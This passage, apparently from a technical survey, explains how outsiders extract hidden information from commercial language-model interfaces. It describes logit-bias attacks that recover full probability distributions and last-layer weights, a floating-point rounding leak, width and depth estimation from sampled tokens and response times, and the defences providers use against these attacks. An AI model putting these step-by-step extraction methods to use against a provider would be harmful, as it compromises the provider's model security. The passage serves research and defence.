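These methods need logprobs for thousands of tokens per prompt, but the interfaces of early 2024 returned only about five. Logit bias made it possible to recover the rest. In the five-token example, it was used to recover one hidden logprob, but a single query can recover several.

Suppose the four-token model has the logits 1, 2, 3 and 0, and an interface returns the three highest logprobs. The attacker already knows from an unbiased query that token 3 is the most likely, and uses it as a reference. Adding 10 to the logits of tokens 1 and 4 brings them into the top three, and the interface returns:

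| Token | Returned logprob | Difference from token 3 | After subtracting the bias of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.314 | 8 | −2 |
| 4 | −1.314 | 7 | −3 |
| 3 | −8.314 | 0 | 0 |

The bias changes the constant in every logprob, but subtracting the reference cancels it, so the last column contains the true gaps between the logits.

Each call that returns K logprobs therefore gives the logits of K − 1 new tokens relative to the reference. In an example from Finlayson and colleagues, the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and K is five, so one full distribution takes 25,000 calls. Using all five places for new tokens would reduce this to 20,000, because the attacker can calculate the changed constant instead of measuring it through a reference. However, the calculation depends on the difference between one and the total probability of the five biased tokens, and with a bias of 100 that difference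 is usually much too small for a computer to store accurately.

OpenAI's interface did not always return the same logprobs for the same query. Finlayson and colleagues assumed that it chose at random among a few slightly different sets of outputs, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. They left the two most likely tokens unbiased and used the gap between their logprobs to identify the set. This leaves only three places for new tokens in each response, and with four possible sets the average number of calls needed rises to about 133,000.

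Carlini and colleagues used fewer tokens by getting several distributions from one query. They gave one token a large bias, so that the model kept repeating it, and gave four others a smaller bias, enough to put them in the top five but not enough for the model to choose them. At each repetition, the interface returned the logprobs of the same four tokens after a text one token longer than before. Ten repetitions from a one-token prompt give 40 logits for 11 tokens of input and output, compared with 20 tokens for ten separate queries.

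Once an attacker has collected the model's image, finding a new distribution takes far fewer measurements. Suppose the first two logit columns in the four-token example are known and a new prompt gives tokens 1 and 2 the logits 5 and 0. The new column must then be twice the second column minus the first, or (5, 0, 5, 10), so measuring two logits gives all four. For a model with a width of 4,096, the attacker needs about 4,096 measurements instead of 100,000. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this takes about 800 calls at five logprobs per call. The more reliable method, which gets four new logits per call, would take about 1,024.

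The saving comes only after collecting the image, which takes 4,096 full distributions at 25,000 calls each, or about 102 million calls. Finlayson and colleagues priced this at $512. The expense makes sense for someone who needs thousands of full distributions, for instance to train an inverter. It would also make sense if one person collected the image and shared it, since it stays valid until the provider changes the last layer.

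### Relying on less than five logprobs

An interface that returns only the top token's logprob and allows only a bias of 0 or −1 still leaks the full distribution. Lowering another token's logit by 1 reduces its share of the total, so the top token becomes slightly more likely. If y is the top token's logprob before the change and y′ is its logprob afterwards, the other token's probability is

p = (exp(y − y′) − 1) / (1/e − 1)

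In the four-token example, applying this bias to token 1 changes the top logprob from −0.440 to −0.384, which gives the correct probability of 0.087. The method works poorly for rare tokens because their effect on the top logprob is small.

The chosen token alone can be enough if the interface uses greedy decoding and accepts a logit bias. As in *Language Model Inversion*, the attacker uses binary search to find the smallest bias that makes a given token the output. That bias is the gap between the token's logit and the top token's. If the interface also returns the top token's logprob, subtracting the bias from it gives the other token's logprob, as Nazir and colleagues note. Without logprobs, the attacker has to measure every token's gap before converting the gaps into probabilities.

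Finlayson and colleagues estimate that the search takes 800,000 calls for 100,000 tokens, but this seems too low, because it allows only eight calls per token. Halving a range of 100 until it is no wider than a millionth takes 27 calls per token, or 2.7 million for the whole vocabulary. If the attacker already has the model's image and needs to measure only 4,096 tokens, the search takes about 110,000 calls.

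Carlini and colleagues found a faster method that biases many tokens at once. If the model returns token k, then k's logit plus its bias must be at least as large as every other token's, so one answer limits the gaps between k's logit and many others. They choose each set of biases to make the returned token hard to predict, because an answer the attacker could have guessed provides little information. The table compares the methods by accuracy and the number of queries they need. Each additional bit of precision halves the error.

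| Method | What the interface returns | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token | Top five logprobs | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Five new tokens per query | Top five logprobs | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Bias of −1 | Top logprob | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Halving the range, one token at a time | Chosen token | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Many tokens at once, hard-to-predict winner | Chosen token | 18.0 | 3.7 |

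The method with five new tokens should need only 0.2 queries per logit, but the researchers had to repeat queries because of its numerical problems. The best method without logprobs needs about 15 times as many queries as the best method with them.

There is little room to improve on 3.7 queries per logit. OpenAI's interface allowed a bias on at most 300 tokens per query, so each answer could identify one of about 300 possibilities, or about 8.2 bits of information. Measuring logits across a range of 100 to the same precision would take at least about three queries per logit, if the logits are independent and spread evenly over that range. Real logits are not independent, as a model's image shows, so an attacker who already has the image can do much better.

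### OpenAI's models in early 2024

Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's permission to test five models that were available on January 1, 2024. They used the reference-token method with forced repetitions. OpenAI confirmed that all five measured widths were exactly right.

| Model | Width | Cost of measuring the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
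| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers recovered the whole last layer only for ada and babbage. After alignment, the typical error was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage, similar to the errors for the two GPT-2 models. They did not try to recover the last layers of the other three models, to keep those weights secure. They also deleted the data from the attack and withheld the GPT-3.5 widths at OpenAI's request. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to block such attacks or make them more expensive, so the prices apply only to the interfaces as they were then.

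Finlayson and colleagues published a width estimate of about 4,096 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They tested a later version, 0125, so we can't use OpenAI's confirmation of the unpublished widths to check this estimate. They first checked their method on small Pythia models with widths from 512 to 1,024, where the singular values dropped exactly at each model's width. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they collected nearly 6,000 distributions, and the drop came between 4,600 and 4,650.

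They chose 4,096 because it is a power of two, as widths traditionally are, and suggested that faulty outputs had inflated the measurement. Each faulty distribution can add a dimension, so this explanation requires at least 504 of them, or more than 8% of the total. That is possible given how inconsistent the interface was. But the assumption about powers of two is weak, since GPT-2 XL has a width of 1,600 and OpenAI's own babbage-002 has a width of 1,536. Ellis and colleagues estimate widths without logit bias, with an average error of 23% on open models. They round their results to multiples of 128, and the only such multiple between 4,600 and 4,650 is 4,608. The published evidence supports an upper limit of about 4,650 better than it supports any exact width.

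### What the last layer does not give away

A model's width is a clue to its size. Finlayson and colleagues note that most known models with a width of 4,096 have about 7 billion parameters, and suggest that GPT-3.5 Turbo may use a similar number for each token. The total could be much larger if the model is a mixture of experts, in which each token uses only some of the parameters.

The last layer is a small part of a model. In Llama 7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, W contains about 131 million weights, less than 2% of the total. Someone who has this layer can turn a hidden vector into probabilities, but needs all the other layers to compute the hidden vector for a new prompt. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer. Finlayson and colleagues argued that knowing the width would not help a competitor improve its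 own model.

Later work has recovered the last layer more completely. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, showed that rounding can reveal the constant that centring removes. The gaps between floating-point numbers double at each power of two, so the same small difference may remain after rounding just below 32 but disappear just above it.

In the paper's example, two tokens have logits of either 30 and 28 or 29.875 and 27.875, which give identical probabilities. The attacker adds 2 to the first logit and just over 4 to the second, so that the second token should win by about 0.0000014. In the first case, the totals are at 32, where the gaps between the numbers the computer can represent are wider. Rounding removes the difference, and the first token wins if the software breaks ties in its favour. In the second case, the totals are just below 32,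 so the difference survives rounding and the second token wins. The chosen token therefore reveals something about the logits that the probabilities do not.

With at most 52 queries of this kind, Chen and Gong can recover the exact logits of two tokens if they know roughly what range the logits are in. The gaps between logits then give the rest. Using only the chosen tokens, they extracted the full last layer, up to the unknown matrix G, of a tiny model with a vocabulary of 512 tokens and a width of 64. This took about 14,300 token choices for each of at least 96 prompts, or about 1.4 million in total, almost all of them to measure the gaps. The typical error in the weights was about a millionth, compared with 0.189 when they left out the constants.

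The attack requires the logits to stay exactly the same from one query to the next. In a test on two other small models, raising the batch size from one to four changed 15 of 16 recovered pairs. Chen and Gong ran all the models on their own servers, where they could control the batch size, but on a commercial service it varies with traffic.

The methods in this section work because the last layer only multiplies and adds. Earlier layers do more than that, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to them. Researchers had previously recovered all the weights of some small neural networks by changing an input number very slightly and measuring the effect on the output. That method does not work on language models, which accept only whole tokens. Language models are also far larger, contain components that the older attacks cannot handle, and return outputs with limited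 precision.

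## What providers withhold, why, and what still leaks

The 2024 attacks on OpenAI's models combined two interface options, logprobs and logit bias. Providers have since restricted both, though not uniformly, and many of the newest reasoning models return no probabilities at all. Outsiders can still estimate a model's size from what remains, but less accurately and at a far higher price.

### What the interfaces return

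OpenAI's rules on logprobs and sampling settings depend on whether the model reasons before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, returns no logprobs and accepts no custom temperature or top-p. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* applies the same restrictions to the other GPT-6 models whenever reasoning is on. Customers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and the guide implies that logprobs and sampling settings then become available. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason. The changelog entry for the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released on November 17, mentions neither logprobs nor sampling settings.

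| Company and models | Logprobs | Related rules | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | No custom temperature or top-p | Autumn 2026 |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Custom temperature and top-p only with reasoning off | Autumn 2026 |
| Google | Top 20 | Returns only a summary of the reasoning | 2026 |
| Anthropic | None | Newer models return only a summary of the reasoning | 2026 |
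| xAI | Top 8 | Same for all xAI models on OpenRouter | 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Top 20 | Weights are public, so anyone who runs the model can see every logit | 2025 |

The OpenAI rows come from the company's documentation. The Google and Anthropic rows come from an article on the website of the publisher O'Reilly. The xAI and DeepSeek rows come from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), whose tests predate both companies' current models.

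The rules for logit bias are harder to establish. OpenAI does not list it among the parameters that GPT-6 customers must remove. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reports that the older gpt-5-chat-latest accepted a logit bias and a custom temperature but refused to return logprobs. A model's behaviour can also differ from the stated rule. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers quote an error message that reasoning models do not support logprobs, yet one developer still received some from GPT-5.1.

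Chauvin and colleagues also measured how common logprobs are across the wider market, using OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models from more than 60 providers. Of its 813 endpoints, each one model from one provider, 710 answered a test request, and 164 of those (23%) returned logprobs. Fireworks AI and Azure returned five per token, xAI eight and the others 20. Many of these endpoints served open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen, so the 23% figure is weak evidence of how often companies that keep their weights private return logprobs.

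The evidence does not support Ellis and colleagues' claim that most commercial interfaces now return one logprob per generated token. None of the five companies in the table does this, and in the OpenRouter test the endpoints that returned logprobs returned at least five. Ellis and colleagues designed their method for measuring a model's width around this claim and the claim that most interfaces no longer accept a logit bias. The method also works when an interface reports the sampled token's logprob along with the top few. The part that measures width cannot work on an interface that returns no logprobs, such as GPT-6 Astra's.

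### Why providers withhold probabilities

Providers have said little about their reasons. OpenAI's documentation and error message state the rule for reasoning models but give no reason for it. Carlini and colleagues quote OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which cited "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications of large-scale models" as grounds for withholding the model's size, hardware and training methods. That 2023 report predates the attacks that measured model widths through the interface, and the quoted passage is about what OpenAI publishes, not what its interface returns.

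Outsiders have suggested more specific motives. The O'Reilly article suggests that providers withhold logprobs to hinder distillation, because a student model learns more from each example when its training includes the teacher's probabilities. It also mentions reports that companies hide reasoning partly to prevent distillation and partly so that models can reason uncensored, which may help with safety. Withholding logprobs can slow copying but does not prevent it. According to the article, Anthropic has never returned logprobs, so the copying campaigns that Anthropic reported against Claude must have worked from text.

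Preventing parameter theft is the best-documented motive, since OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after learning of the 2024 attack. Ellis and colleagues also describe the later, broader restrictions as a response to that research, though they qualify this with "perhaps" in their abstract. Providers may also want to protect hidden prompts, which inverters can recover from full probability distributions. But output2prompt recovers many prompts from ordinary text output, so withholding probabilities offers limited protection.

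Cost is a weaker explanation for withholding logprobs. In the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user speculates that OpenAI ran a second softmax to produce logprobs that hid its special tokens, then dropped the feature. If so, the feature would have taken some engineering work to maintain. But the O'Reilly article says that returning logprobs costs almost nothing. It suggests that providers leave out such controls because most customers want a simple chat interface, and proposes a separate interface for those who need more.

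A provider that hides a model's reasoning cannot return the reasoning tokens with their logprobs. It could still return logprobs for the visible answer, so hiding the reasoning does not by itself require OpenAI's rule.

### The changes after 2024 and the alternatives

Before publishing their attack, Carlini and colleagues told every service they knew was vulnerable. OpenAI and Google responded with measures like those the team had proposed, though the researchers do not say which ones each company chose.

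In 2023, OpenAI had already stopped letting customers combine two options, one that repeated their prompt and one that attached a logprob to each token. Together, the options had given the probability of an entire passage in a single query. Customers could still use either one alone.

The simplest defence against the 2024 attack is to remove logit bias, but developers use it to restrict a model to permitted answers or to imitate the effects of further training. Carlini and colleagues therefore considered replacing it with a list of banned tokens, which would preserve some of these uses.

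A ban list can still leak a little if the interface removes the banned tokens before it computes the logprobs. In the five-token example, suppose the interface returns the top two. Banning A makes it return B and C, whose logprobs are 1 apart. An earlier query has shown that B's original logprob is −1.424, so C's must be −2.424. Banning B as well reveals D. But if customers can ban at most 300 tokens, which was the limit for OpenAI's logit bias, this process stops after roughly 300. An attacker who wants to measure a width of 4,096 needs logprobs for more than 4,096 tokens.

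Providers can also let customers use logit bias or logprobs, but not both in the same query. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this would make their attack about ten times as expensive. An attacker can still recover logits from the chosen tokens alone, so the restriction deters the attack but doesn't fully prevent it.

A provider could instead add random noise to the logits. Enough noise would stop the attack but could make the model less useful. If the noise changed with every query, an attacker could repeat a query 100 times and average the results to make the error ten times smaller. Using the same noise whenever a query is repeated would prevent this, but honest customers would still receive inaccurate probabilities.

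The attack needs at least as many logits per prompt as the model's width, so a provider can try to block it by limiting logit-bias queries per prompt. If each query reveals five logits, a limit of 800 queries yields at most 4,000, too few to measure a width of 4,096. The provider must not base the limit on the real width, because the limit would then reveal it. It would also have to record queries and compare them across accounts, because an attacker could divide the work among many accounts. Carlini and colleagues warn that such a shared record poses privacy risks. They also considered detecting suspicious queries, but attackers have often evaded similar detectors.

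A provider could defend against the attack by changing the model and leaving the interface intact. The attack works only if the last layer just multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, so the provider could insert a wide intermediate layer followed by a nonlinear step. The new last layer would then need more weights than the square of the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is more than 10 billion weights, compared with about 410 million for an ordinary last layer at a width of 4,096.

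An easier defense is to make the model look wider than it is. The provider adds extra directions to the last layer and feeds them small random numbers, which barely affect the probabilities but add to the number of dimensions an attacker counts. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024.

### The case for openness

Developers use logprobs to decide when to trust an answer. If a model gives two categories nearly equal probability, a program can pass the case to a person. Developers first have to check calibration, which is whether answers given 80% probability are correct about 80% of the time. Without logprobs, they have to estimate each probability by sampling repeatedly. A developer in the GPT-5 thread asked OpenAI to restore logprobs for confidence scoring or suggest another method.

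The top 20 token probabilities are enough for many of these tasks but not all. A program that sorts documents into 100 categories may get no probability for 80 of them. The O'Reilly article calls for providers to return at least the top 20 for the entire output, including the reasoning. It describes withholding these probabilities as a policy choice with consequences for medicine, law and other fields where mistakes are serious.

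Outsiders also want logprobs for auditing, because small changes in a model affect its probabilities before they visibly affect its text. Chauvin and colleagues estimated that hourly checks of one interface would cost $0.14 a year with logprobs, compared with $146 or $332 for two methods that use only text. Providers can raise that cost while still offering logprobs. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens per request to GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter, although the monitoring needed only one.

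A provider can support these uses by offering logprobs without logit bias, which prevents the cheap attack on the last layer. The distillation objection is harder to answer, because a student model can learn from the top 20 probabilities, though it would learn more from the full distribution.

### Estimating the width from sampled tokens

Removing logit bias does not completely hide a model's width. Ellis and colleagues' method, NightVision, published in July 2026, uses only the logprob of each token the model samples. As in the 2024 attacks, the attacker needs a table of logprobs with more rows (prompts) and more columns (tokens) than the model's width. Without logit bias, the attacker can fill a cell only by repeating that row's prompt until the model samples that column's token.

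NightVision searches for prompts that spread the model's next-token probability across many tokens, because ordinary prompts concentrate it on a few. It generates strings of five characters from sources such as Arabic, Braille, emoji and mathematical symbols, keeps the ones whose most likely next token has the lowest probability, and changes one character at a time to improve them. A temperature of 2 flattens the distribution further. For one good prompt, the 100 most likely tokens held 68% of the probability at a temperature of 1 and only 14% at 2. For a poor prompt, the top 100 still held 34% at a temperature of 2.

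The attacker then samples each prompt up to a million times. If a token has probability p for each of D prompts, and each prompt gets N draws, the chance that the token appears at least once for every prompt is

[1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]ᴰ

With 20,000 prompts and a million draws for each, a token with a probability of one in 50,000 is almost certain to appear at least once for every prompt. At one in 100,000, the chance falls to 40%, and at one in 200,000 it is practically zero. A modest increase in the number of draws can therefore add many tokens to the set that appears for every prompt.

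NightVision arranges prompts in rows and tokens in columns, then repeatedly removes the row or column with the largest share of missing values. This is because keeping only the tokens that appear for every prompt would waste data. Suppose three prompts have produced tokens A, B and C, while a fourth has produced only A and D. Column D is missing three of its four values, so NightVision removes it first. The fourth prompt now lacks two of the three remaining tokens, so its row is removed next. This leaves a complete table of three prompts and three tokens.

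The singular values dropped sharply at the model's width in the 2024 attacks, but they decline gradually in NightVision's smaller and noisier tables. The method therefore takes the point where the curve bends most and rounds it up to a multiple of 128. For the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, it narrowed the range to between 3,585 and 4,730, then found a bend very close to the true width of 4,096.

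Ellis and colleagues tested the method on 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters. Its width estimates were off by 23% on average, or 9% for mixture-of-experts models. They were within 10% for 12 models, including four where the width was exactly right. The worst errors were between 49% and 64%. When the table contains too few tokens, the method can only give a lower limit on the width, which seems to have happened with Llama 3.1 8B. An error of 23% is also too large to reliably distinguish some common designs, such as the versions of Llama with widths of 4,096 and 5,120, which differ by 25%.

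Each target took between 10¹¹ and 10¹² tokens, with a median of about 4 × 10¹¹. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the median would cost about $400,000. Actual prices vary widely. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 per million input tokens and GPT-6 Sol at $2, so the median would cost about $40,000 on Luna and $800,000 on Sol if all the tokens were input.

Speed could be a bigger obstacle than price. At the largest budget in the tests, each query used about 40 tokens, including about 31 for the model's standard system prompt. The median budget therefore corresponds to about 10 billion queries. At 1,000 queries a second, they would take almost four months, giving the provider plenty of time to notice meaningless five-character prompts repeated thousands of times.

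Ellis and colleagues calculated that NightVision costs 12 to 190 times as much as an attack with logit bias. The comparison favors NightVision in two ways. It covers only the 23 cases in which the method got within 30% of the true width. It is also based on the version of the 2024 attack that uses only the top token's logprob and needs one query per logit. The version that uses the top five logprobs needs a quarter as many queries.

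A provider that returned 20 logprobs instead of one to support confidence scoring would give an attacker little extra information about the model's width. The top 20 tokens for a prompt are nearly the same every time, and NightVision needs thousands of others.

The researchers ran all 32 models themselves and did not test NightVision on a closed commercial model. The largest width tested was 4,096, and a wider model would need more shared tokens and probably a larger budget. The tests show that one logprob per token contains information about width, but not that anyone could afford to extract it from a leading commercial model.

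### Estimating depth and total size from response times

NightVision also uses the time a model takes to respond. Before generating anything, the model has to process the whole prompt, and for long prompts most of that work consists of comparing each token with the others. Ellis and colleagues approximate the response time as

T ≈ β L ℓ² d + α

Here L is the number of layers (the model's depth), ℓ is the length of the prompt, d is the width, α is a fixed delay, and β is a constant that depends on the hardware and software. The attacker estimates α and β from open models of known size, then times the target on prompts of several lengths and solves for L. If two models have the same width and one takes twice as long once the fixed delay is subtracted, it should have twice as many layers.

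The attacker can estimate the total number of parameters from the width and depth. In a design like Llama 3, each layer has about 13d² parameters, where d is the width. A model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 therefore has about 7 billion parameters in its layers, and the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back bring the total to about 8 billion.

If the attacker underestimates the width by 20%, the timing formula overestimates the depth by 25%, because narrower layers would take less time each and more of them would be needed to account for the measured time. The parameter estimate depends on depth times width squared, so the two errors partly cancel and leave it about 20% too low.

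The timing stage needs only about 10 million tokens, but it is imprecise. When the attacker already knew the width, the average errors in depth and parameter count were about 53% on models with at least 3 billion parameters. In a test on larger models that used NightVision's own width estimates, the average error in parameter count was about 65%. For models below 3 billion parameters, the errors were often over 100%, because comparing tokens takes up less of the total time.

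Commercial services add further uncertainty because requests may wait in a queue or run on unfamiliar hardware. The Qwen 3.5 models in the test needed a different value of β even on the researchers' own machines. Ellis and colleagues propose an extra calibration step for different hardware but say they have not tested the timing estimates in varied serving environments. But providers cannot easily hide response times, so this signal remains even if they return no logprobs.

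### The rounding leak

If an interface hides every probability but accepts a logit bias, users can still work out the gaps between logits from the tokens it returns. Chen and Gong's attack, published in October 2026, also recovers the logits' common level by exploiting the change in rounding at each power of two.

To recover two tokens' logits, the attacker first raises the bias of the less likely token until it wins. This gives the gap between the two logits, apart from a small uncertainty about how the software breaks ties, which three more queries resolve. The attacker then uses biases to bring both tokens' logits close to a power of two and checks which token wins. Above the power of two, the winners follow a pattern that repeats every four steps. Up to three queries find the original logit's position in that pattern, and a binary search finds its exact value.

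The number of queries follows from the precision of the 32-bit format. Finding the gap takes at most 23 queries, the tie rule and the pattern take three each, and the final search takes at most 21. The total is at most 50, plus two for choosing the two tokens.

The method requires several conditions:

- The service uses greedy decoding and accepts separate biases for individual tokens.
- It converts each bias to a 32-bit number and adds it to the logit in one rounded step.
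- Its tie-breaking rule and the logits for a given prompt do not change between queries.
- The attacker knows a range that contains the logits.

Chen and Gong tested the recovery on 11 public models from seven families. A version that searches for the right range succeeded on all 128 test prompts with a small Qwen3 model in each of three widely used serving programs: vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. On a busy commercial service, changing batch sizes would probably disrupt the recovery. GPT-6 Astra does not let customers set a temperature of 0, so customers cannot request the greedy decoding that the attack needs.

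The fix is to subtract the largest logit from every logit before adding any bias. Logits of 30 and 28 then become 0 and −2, and so do logits of 29.875 and 27.875, so no later query can distinguish them. The protection is complete only if the subtraction gives exactly the same stored numbers in both cases. In Chen and Gong's experiments, subtracting removed every difference they had seen and left the chosen tokens unchanged under the random biases they tried. It does not hide the gaps between logits, which an attacker can still measure with logit bias.

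### Estimating size from obscure facts

A model's answers alone may indicate roughly how large it is. Researchers previously compared models' benchmark scores with those of models of known size, but better training can raise a score without adding parameters. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li instead uses questions about obscure facts. Ellis and colleagues explain that a model cannot work out such answers by reasoning and must have memorised them, which takes up space in its parameters. Li measures how many questions open models of known size answer correctly and uses the results to estimate a closed model's size.

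Suppose open models with 10 billion parameters answer 20% of the questions correctly, models with 100 billion answer 40%, and accuracy rises evenly with the logarithm of size. We would estimate that a closed model that answers 30% correctly has about 32 billion parameters. If the same model had learned to decline when unsure and so answered only 25% correctly, the estimate would fall to about 18 billion, even though its size had not changed.

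The estimate is therefore reliable only if the closed model learned and reports facts much as the open ones do. Training on more reference works could make a model look larger, and removing them from the training data could make it look smaller. Access to a search engine would invalidate the test, because the model could look up the answers.

Estimates of a model's size based on prompt-processing time and on factual recall have different sources of error. A slow server distorts only the timing estimate, by making the model look deeper, and unusual training data distorts only the recall estimate. If both methods gave similar sizes, that would be better evidence than either estimate alone.

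## What can be learned in principle from full logits, top scores or samples

Reproducing a model's answers requires training a copy on its outputs, because knowing the model's width or size is not enough. How fast the copy can learn depends on what each query returns. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a full distribution provides 100,000 numbers for each position in a text. Top-K logprobs provide at most 20 on the major commercial interfaces, and text-only access provides a single token.

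### Why a distribution teaches more than a token

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave distillation its name. They trained student models on the teacher's probabilities, which they called soft targets, instead of on single correct answers, or hard targets. They argued that the probabilities of wrong answers, which hard targets leave out, contain much of what a model has learned. For example, an image classifier may give a photo of a BMW only a tiny probability of showing a garbage truck, but one many times higher than its probability of showing a carrot.

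Training moves each of the student's logits in proportion to the gap between a target and the student's current probability. With soft targets, the gap for token i is pᵢ − qᵢ, where p is the teacher's distribution and q the student's. With a single sampled token, the target is 1 for that token and 0 for all others. The table shows both cases for the five-token example, where the student initially gives every token a probability of 0.2.

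| Token | Teacher's probability | Change from the full distribution | Change if the sampled token is B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.654 | +0.454 | −0.200 |
| B | 0.241 | +0.041 | +0.800 |
| C | 0.089 | −0.111 | −0.200 |
| D | 0.012 | −0.188 | −0.200 |
| E | 0.004 | −0.196 | −0.200 |

Training on the sampled B moves the student away from A, the teacher's most probable token. These errors average out over many draws, but the noise persists even after the student matches the teacher exactly. At that point, each sampled token still moves the student a little, while training on the full distribution causes no further change.

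Hinton and colleagues measured the benefit of soft targets on a speech recognition model that sorts short stretches of sound into 14,000 classes. Trained on all the data, about 700 million examples, the model classified 58.9% of the test set correctly. Trained on only 3% of the data with hard targets, it reached 44.5% before its accuracy fell. With the same 3% and soft targets from a model trained on all the data, it reached 57.0%, recovering most of the accuracy lost by training on less data.

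In another test, the student's training images included no handwritten 3s. It learned about the digit only from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to 3 for images of other digits. It still recognised about 87% of the 3s in the test set, and 98.6% after the researchers corrected its bias against answering 3. They chose the size of the correction using the same test set, so the higher figure is somewhat inflated.

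When a student model is trained to match a teacher's probabilities, very small probabilities have little effect, even when the ratios between them are informative. Hinton and colleagues therefore raised the temperature of both models during training. Someone who has every logprob from the teacher can do this without the provider's help. Someone who sees only sampled text needs an interface that accepts a higher temperature.

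### How many queries each kind of output takes

*Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains* (Zhao and Zhu, 2023) proves how quickly a student's error can fall with each kind of output. It measures error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common.

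The formulas below give the average error after n queries, for m possible prompts and a vocabulary of V tokens. They leave out constants and logarithms. The last two columns apply them to 1,000 prompts and 100,000 tokens.

| What each query returns | Error after n queries | Queries for an error of 0.1 | Queries for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled token | √(mV / n) | 10 billion | 1 trillion |
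| One sampled token and its probability | mV / n | 1 billion | 10 billion |
| Full distribution | m / n | 10,000 | 100,000 |

With full distributions, the student's error no longer depends on the size of the vocabulary. The student learns the whole next-token distribution for a prompt from one query, so the only remaining error comes from prompts it has not yet seen.

The second row corresponds to an interface that also returns the logprob of the chosen token, which helps only if the student uses it properly. Weighting each sampled token's loss by its probability counts that probability twice, because likely tokens are also sampled more often. Zhao and Zhu proved that a student trained this way converges on the squares of the teacher's probabilities, rescaled to add up to one. In the five-token example, that gives A 0.867, B 0.117 and C 0.016, the same distribution as sampling at a temperature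 of 0.5. They avoided this problem by using a loss based on squared differences between logits.

These are worst-case results. If the teacher gives nearly all the probability to one token, as language models often do, a student can learn from samples much faster than the first row suggests. The analysis also treats prompts as unrelated, so the answer to one gives no information about the answer to another. Nobody could copy a language model under that assumption, because there are far too many possible prompts to learn each one separately. A practical copy depends on some pattern that connects the model's answers to different prompts.

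### Learning a simple model by choosing the prompts

One such pattern appears in hidden Markov models, which were among the earliest language models. A hidden Markov model has a fixed number of hidden states and is in one of them at a time. At each step it outputs a symbol and moves to its next state, both at random with probabilities that depend on its current state. To predict the rest of the text, all one needs from the text so far is the probability that the model is now in each hidden state.

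A language model can be described by a table with a row for every possible opening of a text and a column for every possible continuation. Each cell gives the probability of that continuation after that opening. For a hidden Markov model with ten states, every row is a weighted sum of at most ten basic rows, however many openings there are. The smallest number of basic rows needed to produce every row this way is the table's rank.

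Liu and Moitra (2024) proved in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* that an outsider can efficiently learn any model whose table has low rank. The outsider uses conditional queries, supplying an opening and receiving one randomly sampled continuation each time, and doesn't need to see any probabilities. The number of queries is polynomial in the rank, the vocabulary size, the length of the text and the inverse of the permitted error. An earlier algorithm worked only for some of these models.

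Liu and Moitra's algorithm finds a small set of openings whose rows can be combined to give all the others. To generate text, it updates the weights in the combination after each token. Errors in the weights would normally multiply with every step. The algorithm prevents this by solving an optimisation problem at each token, which replaces the current estimate with the nearest one that the stored openings can produce.

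The outsider must be able to choose the openings, because some hidden Markov models encode a puzzle called noisy parity, which researchers widely believe to be intractable from random samples alone. Cryptographers rely on similar assumptions. Suppose a model writes 100 random bits and then a final bit. The final bit shows whether the number of ones at certain secret positions is odd, except that the model flips it 10% of the time. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of positions, and no known method finds the right one efficiently from random examples.

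The puzzle is easy for anyone who can choose the opening. After 100 zeros, the final bit is 1 with a probability of 0.1. If changing the seventh zero to a one raises this to 0.9, the seventh position is in the secret set. With access to probabilities, 101 queries are enough to find the whole set. With access only to text, repeating each query 15 times and taking the majority answer would almost certainly be enough, for a total of about 1,500 queries.

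The hardness result is therefore little reassurance to a provider whose customers write their own prompts. It also applies only to the models in the class that are hardest to learn. Developers train language models on text that they did not choose token by token, and the models still learn a great deal from it.

### A pattern in the logits of real models

Large language models do not have low rank in Liu and Moitra's sense. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, point out that the likely continuations of different prompts hardly overlap. A model will practically never give the same answer to a question about poker and a question about John Steinbeck, so no row of the table is a weighted sum of the others.

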